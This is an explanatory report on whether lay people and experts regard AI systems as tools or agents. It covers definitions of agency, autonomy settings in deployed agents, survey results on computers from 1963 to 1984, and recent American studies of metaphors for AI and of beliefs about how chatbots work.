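# Tool or agent? What lay people and experts believe AI systems are and could become

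## What it means to call an AI system a tool or an agent

Some people regard an artificial intelligence (AI) system as a tool, a passive instrument like a calculator, while others believe that AI systems already pursue goals or that later ones could. Social scientists have surveyed the general public and people who work on AI about such beliefs since the 1960s, and training in AI seems to change what people believe. These beliefs may also affect how dangerous people think AI is. Those who see it as a tool have reason to worry about the people who use it, while those who see it as an agent may also worry about the system itself.

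### Two definitions

In this report, a tool is something that acts only when and how a person uses it, and has no aims of its own. An agent is a system that chooses actions to reach a goal without being told every step. An "agentic" system has the properties of an agent to some degree, but need not be conscious. The distinction is familiar in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from AI systems, where a 2012 debate was about whether developers could keep advanced AI a mere tool.

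There is no generally accepted definition of "agent". Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the confusion to the 1970s and say it persists at the leading AI companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", whereas Anthropic defines them as systems in which the language model directs its own process and use of software tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions from computer science. The broadest, from a 1995 textbook by Russell and Norvig, covers anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. A much narrower one, from 2023, covers only systems that keep working towards goals over an extended period without anyone specifying their behaviour in advance.

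Two of the seven differ on whether an agent must have its own goals, which matters a good deal for surveys. Franklin and Graesser (1997) require an agent to act "in pursuit of its own agenda", while Wooldridge (1999) requires only that a system act autonomously to meet its design objectives. The definition of agent given above is closer to Wooldridge's because it allows the goal to come from anywhere. A system can therefore stop being a tool without having aims of its own, as with a program that takes a goal from its user and works out the steps. A respondent who calls such a program "just a tool" may mean only that a person supplied the goal. Experiments can also blur the distinction between acting autonomously and having one's own goals. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a study of whom people see as the cause of a harm, varied "self-directedness",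 which covered both freedom from outside control and the generation of goals.

### Degrees of agency

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to draw a line between agents and everything else. They list four marks that raise a system's agency, especially in combination:

- underspecification: the system can reach a goal without anyone spelling out how;
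- directness of impact: its actions affect the world with no person in between;
- goal-directedness: it behaves as if someone had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective;
- long-term planning: its decisions depend on one another over time, or it makes predictions far ahead.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes the text. A more agentic system takes the topic and does the searching and compiling itself. The user no longer has to decide which papers are relevant, but also loses control over that decision.

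For a reader of surveys, three scales are enough to compare tools and agents: how precisely a person must specify the goal, how many steps the system takes without approval, and how much it changes its plan when something goes wrong. No single scale is enough. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but Chan and colleagues say they lack agency because they work strictly within the factory and affect only the product they make.

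The number of steps an AI system takes without approval is often a setting that its operator can change. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agents built on large language models (LLMs, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it), describes three common arrangements. The software may ask before every consequential action, act first and show the result for inspection, or run freely until a warning sign, such as an irreversible operation, makes it stop. The operator can choose a different arrangement for each task. According to Anthropic figures from early 2026, reproduced in the newsletter Latent Space, new users of the company's programming agent, Claude Code, turned on automatic approval about 20% of the time, while experienced users did so more than half the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent almost twice as often, so they were still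 monitoring its work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes in its guidance on human oversight that approving every step becomes impossible as chains of action grow longer.

Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue in *Agents without Agency* that it makes no sense to ask how much agency a model contains. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they describe agency as something observers ascribe to one another and to things. They cite a 2024 experiment by Anicker and Flaßhoff in which some participants, answering a questionnaire afterwards, found a chatbot agentic and others did not. They also suspect that companies want the public to see their products as agents so that they can shift blame onto the products. Chan and colleagues had anticipated this worry about blame and answered that calling a system an agent excuses nobody, since an employer can be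 liable for what an employee does.

The sociological point is a good one about people. Observers of the same machine differ in agency attribution, the judgement that something has goals, makes choices or acts by itself, and surveys measure this variation. But the number of actions a program took before anyone approved one does not depend on the observer. Both are worth measuring, and one can be high when the other is low.

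### From a hammer to a programming agent

The three scales give the following picture of five familiar things.

| System | What a person must specify | Steps without approval | Change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Every movement | None | None |
| Thermostat | One number | Any number, all of them "heat on" or "heat off" | None |
| Chess program | Nothing beyond the goal its builders gave it | Every move of its own in a game | After each reply by the opponent |
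| Chatbot answering one question | A sentence, possibly vague | One reply | Little or none |
| System working for hours on software | The result wanted | As many as the settings allow | After failed tests and error messages |

The rows do not fall into a single order from tool to agent. A thermostat runs for years without approval and a chatbot answering a single question does not, but the chatbot can interpret a vague request.

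Only the hammer seems easy to classify. Under the definitions used here, it is a tool because it doesn't select anything. The sociologist Bruno Latour would object, because he counted anything that makes a difference as an actor, including hammers.

The thermostat seems to be a borderline case of an agent, and papers classify it differently. *Agents and Devices* (2018) places it on the border between device and agent because a rule (below the set temperature, start heating) and a goal (keep the room near the set temperature) describe it about equally simply. *Discovering Agents* (2022) tests whether a system would behave differently if its actions came to have different effects. A thermostat on the wall fails this test because it would carry on as before if somebody altered the heater. The thermostat together with its design process passes, because its designers would have built it differently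 had they known of the alteration. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) excludes the thermostat because it only compares a temperature with a setting and has no way to appraise what matters. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) holds that a theory should explain in what sense even a thermostat behaves like an agent, whether or not it truly is one.

On most accounts, programs that play board games are clearer cases of agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) counts a chess program as goal-directed "because it prefers winning to losing". A mechanical description of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, would be mostly a very long list of numbers, while the goal of winning at Go takes a few words to state and predicts a lot. *Agents and Devices* treats this as a strong reason to describe the program as an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo an intermediate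 grade for autonomy (level 3 on a scale from 0 to 5) but only a 1 for its effect on the world, since it can change nothing but a game. The test in *Discovering Agents* is stricter. It would count only the training process as the agent if a program learned by trial and reward and then stopped learning, because the finished program will not adapt when its actions have new consequences.

A chatbot that answers one question sits close to the tool end. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by who controls the course of the program. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what happens next, and the human keeps control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel go slightly further and credit the ChatGPT of 2022 with "partial autonomy". Newer chatbots are harder to place. According to The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1*, when OpenAI's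 model o3 was asked about an image, it searched the web, wrote code to enlarge part of the picture, and searched again before replying, though to the user this still looks like one question and one answer.

A system that works for hours on a software task is an agent by the definition above. It writes code, runs it, reads the errors and tries something else. The top level of the scale that Mitchell and colleagues propose is "fully autonomous agent", where the system creates and executes new code and is in control. One level down, people decide which functions exist, and the system decides which to use, when and how. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, by which they mean systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints.

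### Intelligence, consciousness and free will

Respondents can easily mistake a question about agency for one about something else, most likely intelligence. A language model fresh from its first stage of training, in which it learns only to reproduce the patterns of human text, can write competently on a vast range of subjects, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* does not count it as goal-directed. Goals come in later, usually when developers train it to follow instructions and to produce answers that human raters prefer. Some philosophers, such as Luciano Floridi, have instead described current AI as agency without human-like intelligence. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, disputes that such systems lack intelligence and doubts that they are agents.

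Calling a system an agent need not imply that it is conscious. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the example of a robot that finds its way across a room and carries out complicated tasks there to show that goal-directed action does not require humanlike beliefs. Nothing in the description requires the robot to feel anything, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes an account of "minimal agency" by Barandiaran and colleagues under which even bacteria qualify, though they have no mental picture of a goal. That account excludes AI, however, because it requires an agent to keep itself alive through its own metabolism.

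Free will requires more than agency. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets out three conditions: the system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires, it has alternatives to choose from, and those states make the difference to its action. A person acting under a compulsion may pursue a goal skilfully and still lack free will by this definition, because they lack control. List thinks that some AI systems may meet these conditions. The usual objection is that a computer only follows its program. He replies that this describes the machine at the wrong level, much as a description of neurons firing leaves out a voter's choice of party. A respondent who says that AI "only does what it is programmed to do" may be denying that it has free will, and could still agree that the program picks its own steps.

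### Is it, could it, will it soon?

Surveys about agentic AI can ask about the present, about what is possible, or about a date. Here is an invented question of each kind:

1. Do any AI systems today have goals of their own?
2. Could an AI system ever have goals of its own?
3. Will AI systems have goals of their own within ten years?

A person can consistently believe that AI systems are not agents today, that they could be, and that they will not become agents. Suppose a retired teacher uses a chatbot to draft letters. She says it is not an agent, because it sits idle until she types. She thinks a machine could be one, since brains are physical things and she sees no reason why a machine could not do what a brain does. But she does not expect it to happen, having seen many promises about computers come to nothing. Anyone who believes that AI systems are agents now or will become agents must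 also accept that they could be. Denying that they are agents today leaves that possibility open, so if most people in a survey deny that AI has goals, it does not follow that they think it never could. Few surveys include a direct question about what is possible.

The wording matters as much as the tense. The first question would no longer be a matter of opinion if "have goals of their own" were changed to "carry out a task for hours without step-by-step instructions".

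As of October 2026, companies sell and use systems that do this. Kiplinger's *The Promise and Challenges of AI Agents for Businesses* describes products that take a description of a project or outcome, operate a computer's files, applications and web browser, and alert a person when they need approval. Microsoft and Google both launched such agents for workplaces in the preceding weeks. Programming is the main use. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports OpenAI's internal estimates that its agents complete, without human intervention, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. It also says that work which looks finished often contains mistakes that people must correct. An executive at the advertising group S4 Capital told Digiday, for *At S4 Capital’s Monks,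 agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*, that its programming agents had run unwatched for 36 to 48 hours on requirements that staff wrote beforehand. Nobody outside the firm has checked his further claim that they made no mistakes. Such long runs are far from typical. In Anthropic's early-2026 figures, half of Claude Code's turns ended within about 45 seconds. Still, some deployed AI systems select their own actions for hours at a time towards a goal that a person gave them, which settles that they are agents in the behavioural sense. Whether they have aims of their own, or mental states behind the behaviour, remains open.

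### Lay people and experts

Lay people are respondents with no professional training in AI, even if they are highly educated in another field, such as surgery or history. Experts are people who research or build AI. Surveys differ in whom they count as experts, so a percentage for "experts" means little unless the reader knows whom the survey included.

Experts also differ in what they know. A machine-learning engineer knows how developers train and run a model, and uses the word "agent" broadly. The field's best-known textbook applies the word to anything that perceives and acts, and *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) observes that the AI community sets much looser conditions for agency than people apply to human beings. An engineer who calls a system an agent may therefore be describing only its software design.

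A philosopher who works on AI brings expertise in the concept. On the standard theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent acts intentionally, and its beliefs, desires and intentions cause what it does. Philosophers then split over what it takes to have such states. For an instrumentalist, it is enough that ascribing them predicts behaviour well, and AI systems face no obvious obstacle. A realist wants the right internal states to exist, and regards it as far from obvious that they do. (A philosopher of action who has never studied AI would count as a lay person here, in spite of knowing more about agency than most engineers.)

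Safety researchers care about agency because it affects control. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, for instance, discusses how developers might limit what a system can do, or remove its goals while keeping its intelligence. Mitchell and colleagues also worry about control, and warn that the risk to people grows as users hand over more of it. But in the same paper they doubt that AI agents have "genuine agency", because these systems have no known mental states. If a survey asked them whether AI is agentic, their answer would depend on how they interpreted the word. Answering a question about the next ten years also takes forecasting skill, which an engineer, a philosopher or a safety researcher may or may not have.

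## The computer as tool or thinking machine in surveys from the 1960s to the 1990s

By 1963, when few people had touched a computer, survey researchers were asking Americans whether it was a useful tool or a machine that thinks. Canadian and Australian researchers asked similar questions over the next twenty years. Most respondents must have known computers only through bills, films and newspapers, which had been calling them brains since 1946.

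### The "giant brain" and the industry's reply

On 14 February 1946 the Moore School of Engineering in Philadelphia showed reporters ENIAC, one of the first large electronic computers, which it had built for the US Army. The machine added 5,000 numbers in a second. It then calculated the path of an artillery shell in 20 seconds, less than the 30 seconds the shell would have taken to land. A person with a desk calculator would have needed about three days. Newspapers soon called ENIAC an "electronic brain", a "wizard" and a "man-made robot brain" in their headlines.

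In *ENIAC*, which draws heavily on her 1993 paper, Martin (1995) analysed the headlines of 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947. The headlines repeatedly presented the machine as a brain, robot, human, calculator or computer, and tended to describe it as fast, intelligent, infallible or conscious. Martin argues that this coverage influenced the public's idea of computers for decades. That may well be right, but she studied only headlines and infers their effect on readers from earlier research on the press. Her articles came from the papers of two computer pioneers, preserved in the files of a lawsuit, and she assumes that they are typical of the coverage.

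Engineers helped journalists create the image. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, they presented ENIAC as an autonomous, intelligent machine, which suited a military keen to show off American technology, and they kept the six women who operated it out of view. Other scientists disliked the image from the start. Douglas Hartree, a British physicist and mathematician who had tested ENIAC, called it a "calculating machine" in the journal Nature in October 1946. When the London Times followed with an article headed "An Electronic Brain", Hartree wrote in to object, and the paper printed his letter under the words "A Misleading Term; No Substitute for Thought". Martin reports that the British press carried on as before.

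The phrase "giant brain" was in use by August 1947, when it appeared in a New York Times headline later found by a contributor to SIGCIS, a historians' mailing list. Edmund Berkeley, a computer consultant, made it famous with his 1949 book *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*. In a passage reproduced in Infostory's *This Day In Information* (2010), he compared the machines to a brain made of "hardware and wire instead of flesh and nerves". *Behind Giant Brains* (1957), published in the electronics enthusiasts' magazine Radio & Television News, called the phrase Berkeley's "much abused term".

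Computer manufacturers had a practical reason to dislike the image of the computer as a brain. If a computer was a brain, it could presumably do an office worker's job, and Collier's magazine asked its readers in the 1950s whether a mechanical brain could replace them. *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry*, a chapter on the history of programmers, describes how IBM set out from the early 1950s to reassure the public. One result was the 1957 film *Desk Set*, which IBM partly sponsored. Katharine Hepburn plays a librarian who suspects that an efficiency expert's new computer will cost her her job. The computer malfunctions when a technician mistakenly asks it about the island of "Curfew" instead of Corfu, and a bobby pin fixes it. The librarian turns out to have little to fear from it. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains*, an article about the research of the historian Charles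 Yood, adds that the industry ran a full public relations campaign against the image, including testimony before Congress.

Experts' public statements about computers may not reflect what they believed. A company that wanted to sell computers to nervous offices had good reason to call them unintelligent, whatever its engineers believed, and the people who unveiled ENIAC had good reason to make it look intelligent. The industry's denials show what it wanted the public to think, but they are weak evidence of what the people who built computers thought. The surveys that follow mostly sampled lay people, so they provide little evidence of this either.

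### Two beliefs that one person can hold

Robert Lee surveyed Americans in 1963 and published his main analysis in 1970. His December 1966 article on the computer's public image, in the trade magazine Datamation, drew on 3,000 personal interviews, probably from the same survey. The magazine's summary mentions public uneasiness over the computer's "purported ability to think".

Lee read people a series of statements about computers and asked how far they agreed with each. Noble and O'Connor, in *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage*, summarise his findings as two independent beliefs: that the computer is an instrument of human purposes, which Lee called the "beneficial tool of man", and that it is a relatively autonomous entity, the "awesome thinking machine". They reused some of his statements alongside others from a 1983 article, without marking which were which.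 Those that mention "electronic brain machines" and the "man-in-space" program sound as if they date from 1963. According to others on the list, the machines can make important decisions better than people, or there is no limit to what they can do.

Lee's two beliefs are factors, which are statistical summaries of answers that go together. Suppose people who agree that computers help science are more likely than others to agree that computers will improve ordinary life. The analyst can then replace both answers with a single score. Each statement has a loading on the factor, a number that shows how closely answers to it follow the score. A loading near 1 means very closely, and one near 0 means hardly at all. A negative loading means that people who agree with the statement tend to have lower scores.

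Lee found two factors and called them independent, meaning that a person's score on one does not help predict their score on the other. If "tool" and "thinking machine" were opposites, one factor would have been enough, with positive loadings for statements about usefulness and negative loadings for statements about thinking. Someone in 1963 might say that computers are a great help to science and also that they think. Another person might agree about science but reject the idea that computers think, and a third might believe that they think and wish that nobody had built them.

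The word "independent" needs some care, because varimax, a common method of factor analysis that Noble and O'Connor used on their own data, forces the factors to be uncorrelated. The lack of correlation it produces is therefore not evidence about people's beliefs. The more important result, that beliefs about usefulness and beliefs about thinking did not sit at opposite ends of one scale, does not depend on this method. A respondent's praise for the computer as a tool therefore does not imply a denial that it thinks.

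Reese, Shoemaker and Danielson (1987), in *Social Correlates of Public Attitudes Toward New Communication Technologies*, sum up the public's view of the computer in the 1963 survey as an "awesome but useful machine". They also cite later work in which opinion about technology again did not fit a single scale from hostile to friendly. In a 1971 national survey by Time magazine and a federation of computing societies, a little over half of respondents thought that computers were dehumanising people and making them too dependent. An even larger share thought computers would improve life, so some respondents must have believed both.

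### Canada in 1971

Social Survey Research Centre's *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972) reports a survey that the Canadian government commissioned to find out whether people would accept computer services in their homes. In June 1971, interviewers spoke to one head of household in each of 1,030 households across the country. They chose addresses so that every dwelling had a known chance of selection, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points. Only 13% of respondents said they had direct contact with a computer.

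In one question, people had to choose between three descriptions of the computer. Sixty percent chose "a very efficient mathematical machine", 19% "just another appliance" and 16% "an intelligent machine". Fewer than half of those who chose "an intelligent machine", or 7% of the whole sample, said that it was more intelligent than the average person. People could pick only one description, even if they thought that a machine must be intelligent to be so good at mathematics, so the question could not capture the mixture of beliefs that Lee had found. Researchers who offer people a list of metaphors for AI today face the same problem.

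The survey also included statements to agree or disagree with, so people could express any combination of beliefs. The last column of this table shows which factor the researchers assigned each statement to.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers are important in scientific research | 86% | 6% | Technological benefits |
| Computers make you think individuals are just becoming numbers | 62% | 29% | Depersonalization and loss of control |
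| There is almost no limit to what computers can do | 53% | 30% | "Supermachine" |
| Computers can make some important decisions better than people | 35% | 50% | "Supermachine" |
| Computers will take over our personal lives | 28% | 60% | Depersonalization and loss of control |
| Computers can think the way humans can | 14% | 77% | "Supermachine" |

Since 53% of the sample saw almost no limit to what computers can do and only 14% agreed that computers think as humans do, at least 39% must have accepted the first statement without the second. These people did not consider humanlike thought necessary for a machine to be enormously capable.

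As in Lee's survey, usefulness and the "supermachine" were separate factors. The fear that computers would take over people's lives belonged to neither and was grouped with worries about unemployment, people thinking less and individuals turning into numbers. People might make the same complaints about a large bureaucracy, and someone could dread being run by computerised offices without imagining that the computer wanted anything. The separation is not sharp, though. The statement about thinking loaded at only 0.27 on the "supermachine" factor, and all seven factors together accounted for just 53% of the variation in answers. The researchers attributed this partly to sampling error and partly to public confusion about computers.

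The researchers classed people who chose "mathematical machine" as having a "realistic" view and those who chose either of the other descriptions as having an "unrealistic" one. The "unrealistic" group expected more benefits from technology. But more than half of that group had called the computer just another appliance, and the researchers did not separate them from those who thought it intelligent, so we can't tell whether people who thought the computer intelligent were more hopeful.

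Experience of computers was not consistently related to belief in their intelligence either. Professionals and managers had the most direct contact with computers (22%) and were the least likely to choose "intelligent machine" (10%). But among other white-collar workers, 16% had direct contact and 19% chose "intelligent machine", compared with 13% and 17% of blue-collar workers. Pensioners, students, housewives and the unemployed had hardly any contact (3%), yet 16% chose "intelligent machine". Professionals and managers also differed from the other groups in education and income, which may explain their answers, and "contact" could mean anything from programming a computer to working near one.

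People used livelier language in the group discussions and interviews that the researchers held in Toronto and Montreal in the last months of 1970, before the survey. Some people in Montreal described the computer as "la savante" or the "machine idéale", and women there seemed to think of it almost as a rival for their families' attention. Young people in Toronto saw it as another appliance, like the kitchen stove. Few people took part, with only fifteen in the two Toronto groups. The moderators had also asked everyone to imagine a machine in the home that could do anything they wanted, so it is less surprising that some went on to talk about an all-powerful one.

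### A tool like a hammer or a lathe

The most direct question about tools comes from a survey by Creative Computing, an American computer magazine. *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (Ahl, 1976) reports that 843 people in the United States and Germany responded between February and July 1975. One of the survey's seventeen statements was "Computers are a tool just like a hammer or lathe". Of the 300 adults, 72.6% agreed strongly or mostly, and 14.7% disagreed. Of the 543 young people, a group that covered students and anyone aged 20 or under, 61.3% agreed and 23.4% disagreed.

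These percentages cannot be generalized to the public of either country. Ahl calls the adults a "relatively balanced cross-section" but does not say how the magazine found them, how many people saw the form without filling it in, or how many answers came from Germany. About a third of respondents had training or experience in computing, a high proportion for 1975. Ahl also gives the share of young people as 36%, but the numbers in the table make it 64%, so he seems to have swapped the two groups. An average over the whole sample would therefore mostly reflect the views of students.

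The gap between adults and young people is more interesting than either figure, although it may not appear in a representative sample. Ahl attributes it to young people seeing a wider range of uses for computers. In support of this, 80% of adults but only 57% of young people agreed with a second statement, that computers are best suited to repetitive, monotonous tasks. On this reading, students who rejected the comparison with a hammer meant that a computer can do many more things than a hammer can, not necessarily that it does them by itself.

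People who agreed could also have meant different things. Some may have meant that a computer does nothing until a person uses it, which is the sense of "tool" in this report. Others may have meant that it is useful, or that the user is to blame when something goes wrong. Creative Computing's *Computers and Society Questionnaire* (1976) has no statement about thinking or intelligence that might help to distinguish these meanings. However, about 70% of its respondents agreed that programmers and operators make mistakes while computers are mostly free of error, so most of them at least blamed people for mistakes.

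### Distrust in Australia

In 1983 Morrison repeated Lee's study with students at the University of New England in Australia. Noble and O'Connor quote his main finding, that a factor of negative attitudes accounted for the largest share of the variation in answers. This factor covered fears about lost jobs, dehumanisation, the reliability of computers and their power over people's lives. In Lee's survey, the "beneficial tool" factor had accounted for the largest share. Morrison thought attitudes might have changed between the two surveys.

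The comparison doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The share of variation a factor accounts for depends on how much people differ on its statements, not on how many agree with them. If nearly every student in 1983 took it for granted that computers were useful, the statements about usefulness would explain little variation. A questionnaire with many gloomy statements is also likely to produce a large gloomy factor. The change may not have been recent or Australian either, since depersonalization and loss of control was already the largest factor in the Canadian survey twelve years earlier. The samples also differed, as Morrison surveyed students at one university and Lee had surveyed the American public.

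Zoltan and Chapanis found a similar division when they gave 64 statements to accountants, lawyers, pharmacists and physicians in Baltimore in 1982. All of them count as lay people in this report, despite their education. Noble and O'Connor say that the first factor in the responses closely resembled Lee's beneficial tool, while the second described computers as dehumanising, impersonal, cold and unforgiving. Lee's second factor had instead described an awesome machine that thinks.

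Noble and O'Connor's own survey may help explain what happened to the idea of the computer as a thinking machine. In April 1984 they invited users of the new computer catalogue in the University of New England's library to answer questions at the catalogue terminal. They kept 271 sets of answers after discarding about a third as incomplete or obviously careless. The sample excludes anyone who disliked computers enough to avoid the terminal. The researchers set their program to find two factors, which they called distrust and positive acceptance.

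The statement "Computers have their own minds, which the user is powerless to alter" had a loading of 0.61 on distrust and almost none on acceptance. It grouped with complaints that computers refuse to trust their users and that their programs act as if they always know best. The claim that computers can make important decisions better than people had loadings of about 0.32 on both factors. The claim that there is no limit to what computers can do also had positive loadings on both, with the stronger one on acceptance. In this sample, admiration for a computer's abilities went with both acceptance and distrust, while the idea that it had a mind of its own went only with distrust. This pattern may not hold outside the one library surveyed.

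By then computers were arriving in homes, and survey researchers were asking about other things. Reese and his colleagues interviewed 1,076 Texans by telephone in early 1984. The survey's statements about new communication technologies covered cost, fairness, privacy, personal control and the need to know about computers, but none was about thinking.

### Thinking and agency

These researchers asked whether a computer thinks, which is closer to a question about intelligence or consciousness. None of them asked whether it has goals or chooses its own steps, and a person could easily answer the two questions differently. Somebody who knew that a chess program picks its own moves in order to win could still have told the Canadian interviewers, correctly, that computers do not think the way humans do. Somebody else might have said that computers do think, because they can do sums, while assuming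 that people dictate every step. Treating their answers as a measure of belief in something like agency would misclassify both people.

The wording "the way humans can" also sets a high bar. A person who believed that computers think in their own way should have disagreed with the statement, and would have been counted in the 77% who did. The tense is another limitation, because "can think" refers to the machines of 1971 and "will take over our personal lives" is a forecast. No statement was about what a computer could ever become, so the 14% cannot be compared with a present-day figure for people who think that AI could become agentic.

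Two of the statements come closer to agency than the rest. One is the Australian statement about computers with minds of their own, but it also says that the user is powerless, so someone who was just frustrated with the catalogue might have agreed with it. Most library users seem to have disagreed. The other is the Canadian statement about decisions, since deciding involves choosing between actions. Thirty-five percent agreed that computers can make some important decisions better than people, so at least 21% of Canadians agreed with this without agreeing that computers think as humans do. The interviewers did not ask whose goals those decisions would serve.

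## What lay people believe about AI systems today

Most respondents in the early surveys had no direct experience with computers. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, lay people have been able to question an AI system and judge its replies. Researchers have asked them what AI resembles, how a chatbot produces its answers and which mental capacities it has. Few of these questions were directly about agency. Nearly all of these respondents were American, and most answered before 2025, when AI agents could do much less than they can now.

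### Metaphors for AI

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to describe AI in their own words, whereas the Canadian researchers of 1971 had people choose between three descriptions of the computer. Each person was told there were no wrong answers and completed the sentence "AI is like..." with the best metaphor they could think of for how AI works. The researchers recruited 12,933 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, at about 1,000 a month between May 2023 and August 2024. Technical problems left them without data for four of those sixteen months.

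To guard against answers written by chatbots, the researchers disabled copying and pasting and threw out 276 responses that resembled ChatGPT's. That left 11,790 metaphors. A language model converted each one into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and a clustering program sorted about 80% of the metaphors into 50 groups. The researchers then discussed the groups and merged them into 20 categories. The "synthesizer" category, for example, includes both a chef who combines ingredients and the stringing together of ideas. They put each leftover metaphor into the category closest in meaning, unless none was close enough. About a tenth of the metaphors stayed unclassified.

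The most common categories were tools, such as calculators or Swiss Army knives (10%), brains (10%), search engines (9%), assistants (8%), robots (8%) and computers (7%). Only one person in ten chose an ordinary tool, but a library or a search engine also does nothing until somebody uses it. Cheng and colleagues do not divide their categories into tools and agents, though their counts allow a rough division:

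| Kind of thing | Categories | Share of metaphors |
|---|---|---|
| Things people use | Tool, search engine, computer, library, mirror | 35% |
| Things that act | Assistant, robot, genie, child, teacher, friend, lifeform, animal, god, folklore character, thief | 35% |
| Hard to place | Brain, force that will shape the future, synthesizer, unexplored realm | 20% |
| Unclassified | | 10% |

The tie in the first two rows doesn't mean much because the categories are too coarse. One answer in the "computer" category described "a computer deciding exactly how to research and respond to a prompt", which is close to the definition of an agent. Some of the people who chose an animal were thinking about how AI learns, much as a dog learns tricks for rewards, and didn't mention its goals. Many of the things that act are helpers, such as an assistant or a genie, which work out how to do something but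 take the goal from someone else. These comparisons suggest an agent without aims of its own. Only a few small categories, such as thieves (0.5%) and lifeforms that might grow beyond human control (2%), suggest an agent with its own aims.

The researchers also measured how human-like the metaphors were. They used a language model to compare the probability of "he" or "she" with that of "it" in place of "AI" in each participant's sentence. "He is a teacher" is more probable than "It is a teacher", so a comparison with a teacher counted as human-like. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period. Comparisons with teachers, friends, assistants, children, robots and gods became more common, while comparisons with computers, search engines and mirrors became less common. The share of comparisons with tools did not change significantly. Using a related method, the researchers found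 that the metaphors came to imply 41% more warmth and 8% less competence.

This is weak evidence that more people came to see AI as an agent. The score depends heavily on the noun a person chose, and somebody who calls a chatbot a friend may mean only that it is polite. The researchers also did not follow the same people from month to month, so they could not tell whether anyone changed their mind.

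Women and non-binary people (whom the researchers grouped together), non-white people and people over about 37 used human-like metaphors more often than others did. Women and non-binary people were more likely to choose robots and genies, and men to choose teachers, search engines and computers. Genies and gods were more common among non-white participants, and search engines among white ones. Older people were more likely to compare AI to a friend. Younger people more often chose search engines and mirrors, but also genies, children and animals. Of the groups that more often pictured AI as human-like, older and non-white people trusted it more than younger and white people did, but women trusted it less than men did.

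### How people think a chatbot works

It is hard to tell from a metaphor what a person thinks a chatbot is doing when it answers. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research put this question directly to 2,301 American adults, and weighted the answers to represent the country. They also published their data, from which Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, worked out these results:

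| What AI is doing when it answers | Share |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing what words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a person writes in the background | 6% |

The correct answer is that a chatbot guesses the next words. Two-thirds of respondents chose the database or the script, so they thought the chatbot's answers existed before anybody asked a question. Such a chatbot would make very few choices. The 6% who imagined a person in the background did think an agent was at work, but they thought that agent was human.

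The pollsters also asked how AI learns to write. Thirty-nine percent correctly answered that it reads huge amounts of text. A third thought that programmers had written down rules, and 23% thought that people had typed in answers to millions of questions. College graduates and frequent users did better than others. Members of Generation Z, the youngest adults, did best, while older people tended to choose the programmers' rules. But frequent users did no better on the question about what a chatbot does when it answers. Only 27% of them knew that it guesses words, and 44% thought that it looks up answers in a database.

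These beliefs fit with calling AI a tool, since it is hard to see how a machine that fetches stored answers or follows its programmers' rules could have aims of its own. The poll did not test that connection, however. The 28% who knew about word-guessing do not necessarily think of AI as an agent either. "It guesses the next word" is a mechanistic explanation, meaning that it accounts for behaviour by parts and rules, and people can use it to deny that anything more is going on. One participant in the metaphor study called AI a computer predicting the next word and added that it "has no understanding". The database answer is slightly less wrong than it looks, because some chatbots search the web before they reply.

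The four shares add up to 100%, so people who didn't know the answer seem to have had to guess. Guessing probably also explains the answers to a question about what it means for an AI to "hallucinate". 51% knew that it means making things up, but 21% chose "the AI creates images in its mind" and 18% chose the answer that AI gets overwhelmed by too many questions. Many of the 39% of Americans who gave those two wrong answers had probably never met the term and picked an answer that fit the sound of it, rather than believing that AI has something like imagination or stress.

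### Planning and feeling

Psychologists study beliefs about minds more systematically by giving people a list of mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired, and asking them to rate how much something has each one. They then use factor analysis, the method behind Lee's two beliefs about the computer, to find which ratings go together. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two common results. In some studies the ratings form two groups, which psychologists call agency (roughly, the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel). For example, a person might rate a chess program high on planning and zero on pain, and a newborn baby the reverse. In other studies the ratings form three groups, for body, heart and mind.

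"Agency" in this sense combines how well something thinks with whether it sets its own goals. Finding out whether people see AI as a tool requires separating the two, because a tool can be very good at calculating without setting its own goals.

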